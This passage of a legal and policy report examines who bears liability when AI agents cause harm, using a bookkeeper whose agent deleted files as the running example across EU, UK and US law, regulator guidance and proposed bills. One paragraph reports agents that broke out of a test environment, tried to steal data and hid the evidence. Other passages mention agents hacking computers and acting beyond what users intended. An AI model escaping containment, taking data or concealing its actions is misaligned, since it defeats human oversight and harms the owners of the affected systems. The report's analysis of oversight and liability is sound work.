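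The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, an Austrian judge can interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, but cannot apply Article 15 itself to an agent's terms. The injured person might have to sue the Austrian state for failing to act in time.

### Unfair terms in the EU

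For losses that product liability rules don't cover, Europeans must rely mainly on contract law. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 protects consumers, meaning people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession. A term that the consumer could not negotiate does not bind her if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to her disadvantage.

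An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair, such as those that limit liability for a consumer's death or injury, or that inappropriately limit their rights when the company performs badly. The directive does not make any particular disclaimer void outright, but member states can be stricter. Germany, for example, bars companies from excluding liability for gross negligence in their standard consumer terms.

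Consumers also have procedural advantages that Americans lack. A judge must consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer does not raise the point. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the Court of Justice held that judges may not replace an unfair term with a milder one, because companies would then risk little by including unfair terms. If a court found the $120 cap unfair, for example, it could not raise the cap to $5,000. This rule does not help customers who assume an invalid cap is binding and never complain.

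A company cannot easily avoid these rules with a clause choosing foreign law. In a 2016 case against Amazon, the court held that such a clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that only the foreign law applies, even though they keep the mandatory protections of their home country.

### What British law forbids and what it tests

Britain kept the EU's fairness test in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which applies to people acting wholly or mainly outside their business. The test covers notices as well as contract terms, so a company cannot avoid it by moving a disclaimer from the terms to an on-screen notice.

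The act also contains a rule that is well suited to agents. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the supplier must repair it or pay compensation. The supplier can limit this liability only with a fair term. Some agents may legally count as services instead, in which case the supplier cannot exclude its duty to take reasonable care or cap its liability below the price the consumer paid.

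For business customers, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 makes many disclaimers in a company's standard terms valid only if they are reasonable, and the company has to prove that they are. When judging a cap on liability, the court considers what resources the company could expect to have and whether it could have bought insurance.

| Law | Disclaimers that are void outright | Disclaimers that must pass a test |
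|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Any limit on a claim under the directive | None |
| EU Unfair Contract Terms Directive | None, though member states may add some | Most terms that a consumer could not negotiate (fairness) |
| Consumer Rights Act 2015 | Limits on liability for death or injury caused by negligence, or for digital content of unsatisfactory quality; total exclusion of the duty of care in services | Most other terms and notices, including limits on liability for damaged files (fairness) |
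| Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 | Limits on liability for death or injury caused by negligence | Limits on liability for other negligent harm, or for breach of a contract on standard terms (reasonableness) |

Two software cases illustrate the reasonableness test. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a program overstated a district's population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost more than £1 million. The supplier had capped its liability at £100,000 but was insured for £50 million, and the courts held that the cap was unreasonable. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced a cap equal to the price of the software because two experienced businesses of similar strength had negotiated the deal. A sole trader who accepts an AI company's terms online is in a position much closer to the council's than to that of Watford Electronics.

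Both British acts also weaken the argument that a user accepted the risk. If a company tries to exclude its liability for negligence, the user's knowledge of the disclaimer does not by itself mean that she accepted the risk. The company could still argue that she was careless.

The 1977 act has a gap on indemnities. Its section on them protected only consumers, and Parliament removed it when it passed the 2015 act. A business customer asked to cover an outsider's claim under an indemnity would have to argue that the clause does not clearly cover the provider's own negligence. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm.

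### Britain's plans for software

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old EU directive, still governs product liability in Britain. It bans contract terms that limit liability under it, but it covers only goods and electricity. In a draft statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded that the act applies to AI built into a physical product, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. The act would therefore cover a robot vacuum that injured someone, but it is uncertain whether it covers an agent sold purely as software. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that an injured person without a contract would most likely have to prove negligence.

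That may change. The Law Commission, the independent body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, called the 1987 act "no longer fit for purpose" in *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for a review. Its provisional proposals, published in October 2026, would extend the act to software and AI systems, however companies deliver them, and to the destruction and corruption of data. They would also let courts presume a defect in cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to pass a law, so British users are unlikely to benefit before 2028.

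The rules may also differ within the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland will adopt the EU directive, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so someone in Belfast could have a claim for deleted photographs that someone in Birmingham lacks.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how companies build and use AI. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can supervise it effectively, rather than just tell users to supervise it. These supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Deployers must assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

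These duties are much more demanding than an instruction to review outputs, but their wording leaves room for weak compliance. A provider might claim that a banner about over-reliance keeps users aware of it. The experiments on banners suggest that such a banner would change little, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that people catch errors when using the system.

The duties also do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that sorts a bookkeeper's files would probably not be high-risk.

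Where the duties do apply, they could help an injured person win damages. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. If a medical agent could not be stopped in an emergency, its provider would have to prove that the agent was not defective.

### The bookkeeper in Munich and in Bristol

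Suppose the bookkeeper lives in Munich and uses an agent that went on sale in the EU in January 2027. It deletes the same photographs, ledgers and client records.

The directive covers her photographs because she kept them for private purposes, even though she bought the agent for work. She could argue that the public is entitled to expect a recovery folder, and neither the notice on her screen nor the $120 cap would defeat her claim. If a specialist could recover the pictures from her disk for $1,500, and the court reduced her damages by a third because she had no backup, she would get $1,000. If nobody could recover them, she might get very little, because the directive leaves compensation for emotional loss to national law, and German law rarely allows any for lost belongings.

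The same command deleted her ledgers, but she used that data professionally, so the directive does not compensate her for the $12,000 it costs to rebuild them. The directive would exclude even a photograph if she had also used it on her business website. The client's records are professional data as well, and if the client is a company, it cannot claim under the directive anyway.

The result would again be different if the agent started a fire by overheating her home, and the fire destroyed a computer she used for both work and private life. The directive would cover the computer. It also covers financial losses that result from damaged property, so she could try to claim the cost of rebuilding the ledgers. The provider would answer that such a claim gets around the exclusion of professional data, and the courts will have to decide.

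She would otherwise need a contract claim for the ledgers. The EU's unfair-terms rules would probably not help, because the Court of Justice treats someone who contracts for both private and business purposes as a consumer only if the business purpose does not predominate. But German law also tests standard terms between businesses for fairness, and German courts rarely let a company limit its liability for breaching a central contractual duty to less than the foreseeable loss. A $120 cap would probably be unenforceable there.

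In Bristol she would have no product liability claim for deleted files today. She would sue under her contract, which would normally include a promise of reasonable care, and the 1977 act would require the provider to justify its cap and its exclusion of damages. If the provider could not justify them, and the court found that it had been careless, she could claim the $12,000 and, if the loss was foreseeable, the $30,000 she owed her client. If the court reduced her damages by a third for the missing backup, she would recover $28,000 of the $42,000. She might therefore recover more of her business losses under British law than under the new EU directive, even though British law does not yet clearly treat her agent as a product.

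The provider's best defence in Bristol may be a clause choosing California law. The 1977 act overrides such a clause if the provider included it wholly or mainly to escape the act, but that purpose is difficult to prove if the provider is based in California and uses the same clause for everyone.

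## What regulators and legislators have said

Regulators have begun to comment on AI agents specifically, and most have said that a business cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its agent. They usually mean a business that uses an agent to deal with its customers, such as an airline with its passengers. That principle does not settle whether a company that sells an agent to a user, such as a bookkeeper, can make the user bear the cost of the agent's mistakes.

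### Businesses that use agents to serve customers

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on March 9, 2026. It tells businesses that they are "responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way" as for an employee's conduct, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law may have to compensate customers and pay a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

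The CMA also expects people to check on the agents. If an agent handles refund requests, for example, somebody with suitable experience should regularly read its exchanges with customers. This is a kind of review instruction, but it is addressed to a company, which can pay trained staff to look for faults and can change the agent when they find one. Regular checks are more realistic than approving every action, and they work reasonably well for refunds because the company can correct a wrong decision later.

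The CMA's guidance does not cover what an agent's maker may write in its own terms. The CMA suggests that deployers use the guidance in discussions with their suppliers, so the two companies must bargain over who ultimately pays. A supermarket chain might get its supplier to share the cost of claims, while a small shop that signs up online will probably have to accept the supplier's liability cap.

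On the same day, the CMA published a research report, *Agentic AI and consumers*, which also considers agents that consumers use for themselves. The law firm HSF Kramer lists some of the risks, including that mistakes have worse consequences as agents become more autonomous, and that personalized help can turn into manipulation or make it hard to switch to another company. These concerns are closer to the bookkeeper's, but the report is not binding.

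Singapore's guidance discusses the user's role in more detail. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for organizations that use agents. It recommends limiting what an agent can access, requiring a person's approval at important points such as before an irreversible action, and checking whether that oversight works. One of its four parts concerns "end-user responsibility", but the organization's job under that heading is to inform and train its users, and a one-line disclaimer on the screen would be a poor substitute for that.

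Financial regulators have mostly directed their comments at the firms they supervise. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended. It suggested firms consider where a person should supervise the agent and how to restrict what it can do. Regulators are also examining bank terms that treat an agent's transfers as the customer's own. Those terms are more relevant here because they shift losses onto customers.

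European law could turn a provider's review instruction into a legal duty for deployers of high-risk AI systems. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires them to follow the provider's instructions for use, as Hennis (2026) points out in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*. If those instructions required a person to check every rejected loan application, a bank that skipped the checks would break the law. But these rules do not apply yet and would probably not cover the bookkeeper's agent.

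### The FTC's rule on fine print

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a provider that misleads its own users, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC judges the overall impression. A true statement in fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline.

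The Ninth Circuit applied the rule in *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), holding that a mailing was deceptive even though its small print was accurate. The company mailed checks, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Under small print on the back, anyone who cashed the check agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. About 225,000 people and small businesses cashed one, and fewer than 1 percent of them used the service.

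The FTC applied its deception rule to an AI service in the DoNotPay case. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop comparing its service to a lawyer unless it had evidence. The commission made the order final in February 2025.

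DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. But the FTC could take the same approach to a provider that advertises an agent as working unattended, and ask what evidence the provider had that people can safely leave the agent unsupervised. A notice telling users to review the agent's commands would not be such evidence, and it suggests that the provider had doubts. A provider could defend the advertisement by showing that the agent waits for approval before it deletes anything permanently.

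In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons. Although the subject is different, the agency refers to "explicit and implicit representations" about how well AI systems suit particular tasks. A provider could therefore mislead people without using the word "safe", for example by showing a video of a customer sleeping while the agent clears out her files.

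Section 5 also bans unfair practices, and a review instruction could matter a great deal under that ban. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The provider would argue that users could have avoided the deletions by reading the commands. The FTC could respond by citing the test in which paid professionals refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands.

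In 2016, a federal judge rejected a comparable argument from Amazon, which said parents could have avoided the charges their children ran up inside apps on the parents' accounts. The judge thought it unreasonable to expect parents to look out for purchases in apps labeled "free". Similarly, customers who buy an agent because it needs no supervision may not expect to have to supervise it.

Even a successful FTC case might not help the bookkeeper much. She cannot sue under the FTC Act herself, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision left the agency with fewer ways to recover money for consumers. Many states have similar laws that let consumers sue, though some exclude business purchases.

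### Rytr and the view that agents are tools

The FTC has changed its position on when a provider is responsible for what people do with its product. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. In 2024 the agency accused the company of giving its subscribers the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature.

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he argued that a tool with many uses does not become unlawful just because some customers might deceive people with it. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and that December the agency canceled the Rytr order because it did not meet the requirements of Section 5 and burdened innovation.

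A provider that cited the reversal to show that users are responsible for what they do with a tool would be relying on a different kind of case from the bookkeeper's. A Rytr subscriber who posted a fake review had chosen to deceive people, whereas the bookkeeper never chose to delete her ledgers. The reversal also doesn't change the rule on advertising, so the FTC can still act when a provider makes misleading claims of its own.

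At a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on September 25, 2026, Ferguson objected to descriptions of agents that "break loose", as if they had wills of their own, and compared agents to tools. He said that if somebody tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Hennis, Ferguson added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, their records later showed that the systems were following instructions.

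Commentators disagree about whom Ferguson meant. Reuters took him to mean developers who give agents instructions during tests. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) presents his remarks as a message to businesses that use agents. Hennis thinks Ferguson's reasoning applies to whoever gave the instruction, who in a company is often an employee.

On Hennis's reading, Ferguson's reasoning could count against the bookkeeper, because she told the agent to sort her files. But she did not tell it to delete them. The comparison with a tool works well only when the agent does what somebody asked. A carpenter is normally responsible for where he drives a nail, but if the head flies off his new hammer, the manufacturer may be responsible.

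In a similar example from Hennis, a sales team lets an agent change customer records and asks it to merge duplicates, but the agent merges two records that were not duplicates. Hennis would hold the developer responsible for any fault in how the agent matches records, and the team responsible for granting that access without a review step. That division suits a company with technical staff better than a sole trader who uses the default settings.

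### The FTC's investigation

Five days after Ferguson's speech, an FTC official told Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry. According to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the agency planned to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. CBS News reported in mid-October that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI.

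Ferguson already had concerns about the companies, but an attack on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models, made the matter more urgent. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment, tried to steal data and hidden the evidence, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan reports that the investigation covers safety controls, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

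In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had built the agents and given them their task, so no customer could share the blame. The investigation may establish what precautions a careful developer takes, which would help someone suing for negligence. It will not necessarily settle who is liable when a customer gave the instruction.

Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on records to make companies keep detailed logs of who authorized a task, what the agent could access and which limits applied. Such logs could help either side in a dispute over a deletion, since they might show that the bookkeeper approved the command in half a second, or that the screen never displayed what the command would do.

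### What regulators have decided about supervising cars

No regulator appears to have ruled on whether telling users to review an AI agent's work is an adequate safeguard. As with court decisions, the closest examples concern Tesla's Autopilot.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. According to the recall notice, Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but sent the cars a software update with more alerts.

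The regulator closed that investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers played a part. It also found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It then opened a second investigation into whether the update was good enough, partly because drivers had to turn on some of the changes and could easily turn them off.

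The regulator was deciding whether the cars were safe to sell, not how to divide damages, but it still judged the instruction by how drivers actually behaved. By that standard, a review prompt would need a closer look if users approve 97 percent of the time or if they can switch it off.

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla stated on its website that the features required a driver's active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The department argued that this disclaimer contradicted the advertising and did not stop it from being misleading. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's decision that the marketing was misleading. Two months later, after Tesla changed its wording, the department dropped a threatened suspension of the company's sales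 license.

That is probably the best precedent for a complaint about an agent that is advertised as working unattended but whose notices require supervision. But it concerns only what a company may advertise, so a provider could comply by changing the slogan, leave the notice unchanged, and still argue in court that the user should have followed it.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals would make it easier to hold somebody liable for an agent's actions, but only the AI LEAD Act directly attacks disclaimers.

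| Bill | Stage reached | Who would be liable | Effect on a provider's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Developers of defective AI systems, and deployers in some cases | Voids waivers of rights and unreasonable limits on liability |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Developers whose agents harm outsiders | Little direct effect, because a cap does not bind outsiders anyway |
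| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in the Senate, October 2026 | Developers and operators of agents that hack computers | None directly |

None of the three has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

#### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. Its Republican sponsor, Senator Josh Hawley, says parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that breaks and injures their child, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

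Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act would cover the disclaimers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a contract term would be unenforceable if it waives a person's rights, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm caused by an AI system. The section applies to both consumer contracts and contracts between developers and deployers. The bookkeeper would qualify as a deployer even though she bought the agent for work, because the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system for their own "personal or commercial use".

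She would have a strong argument that a $120 cap on a $42,000 loss is unreasonable. The clause excluding all damages would be even harder to defend, and the ban on ruling out courts and procedures might also defeat the arbitration clause. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the provider would have more trouble dismissing her ledger claim as a mere economic loss. The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the agent had deleted her files earlier.

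The bill would also make defects easier to prove. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific fault if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. It could not do so if other causes alone were responsible. The provider would therefore have to argue that the bookkeeper's failure to review the command was the only cause, which is difficult when the provider's own agent chose the command.

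The review instruction would still have some value to the provider. A developer would have to warn of foreseeable risks as a reasonably prudent person would, so a clear notice could answer a complaint about missing warnings. A user who intentionally misuses a system "contrary to its intended use" would also take on a developer's liability, so providers might state in their terms that the agent is intended only for supervised use. But a user who merely missed a bad command would have a good defense, because she did not intentionally misuse the system.

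Section 302 is riskier for the bookkeeper. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, an injured person could hold a deployer liable to the same extent as the developer. The client could recover its $30,000 from her without showing she was careless. She could ask the developer to repay her, but an insolvent developer may have nothing left. The rule protects victims at the expense of small businesses, which may not be able to judge whether a new AI company will survive.

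There are two good objections to section 201. The word "unreasonably" is vague, and companies would have to wait for courts to explain it. The section also covers deals between large companies, so a bank whose lawyers accepted a $5 million cap in return for a lower price could later ask a court to set the cap aside. A judge could reasonably uphold such a cap, but the developer might not know that until after a lawsuit.

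The sponsors argue that liability leaves developers free to choose their own precautions, because the bill does not prescribe any. Its endorsers include the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, who would benefit from more lawsuits.

#### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act and is inviting comments before introducing a bill. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

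Under strict liability, the client would not have to prove that the provider was careless, which is the hardest part of its claim. But the provider could still try to recover the $30,000 from the bookkeeper under its indemnity. If Congress wants developers to bear the cost, a strict liability law would have to bar such indemnities.

Ferguson prefers to find out first whether existing consumer and product liability laws are inadequate. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators in September to adopt strict liability but also praised the common law's ability to adapt to new situations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

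#### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the bill was introduced on October 1, but the senators' press release that day, carried by Targeted News Service, only announced it.

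Under the bill, as 葉 describes it, an operator would be liable if she knew that her agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. Both could face criminal charges as well as lawsuits.

That test is fairly generous to users, because it would not be enough that they should have known. But it would give providers a new use for their notices. If a user's agent broke into another company's computers, the provider could cite its warnings as evidence that she knew this might happen. As with assumption of risk, a prompt that named the danger would be much better evidence than a general notice.

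The bookkeeper would gain nothing from this bill, since an agent that deletes files on its user's own computer has not hacked anyone.

Lawyers disagree about whether Congress needs to change the hacking law. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) interviewed Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring charges over these incidents under the current law. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the access was unauthorized, and nobody at the companies told the agents to hack anyone. Bailey also doubts that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to all technologies. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks a company can no longer claim ignorance after the second or third incident. This argument is stronger for negligence than for crime, because a company can know that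 an accident might happen again without intending it.

Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more worried about losing ground to China. Senator Joni Ernst acknowledged people's fears about AI but insisted that the country must keep innovating. Republicans are not united, though. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes another draft, the Trump America AI Act, which would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

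### The administration's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration opposes new safety rules and has argued that the threat of liability will make AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, takes a similar view. Eastland reports that Trump has also suggested the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

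On September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House, which Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, but did not specify what would happen if they failed to do so.

Relying on liability has advantages. Courts can respond to accidents that no legislator foresaw, and a company that knows its own product can often find a cheaper precaution than a regulator would. But lawsuits come after the harm, and they give companies a reason to take precautions only if injured people can win enough to make suing worthwhile.

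The administration has also been less consistent than Bessent's statement suggests. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "light-touch" framework for federal AI law. According to The Fulcrum's summary, the framework recommends that developers not be held responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. A provider could try to present a user's failure to review an agent's commands as misuse. If Congress protected developers from liability for misuse without defining the term, companies would have a reason to write longer lists of things users must never do.

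Bessent's approach also depends on AI companies' contracts, since a provider that owes a customer at most $120 has little reason to build a recovery folder. Liability could give providers that reason only if Congress or the courts limit how much of it their terms can remove. Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act would set such a limit, but the administration has not included one in its case for relying on lawsuits.
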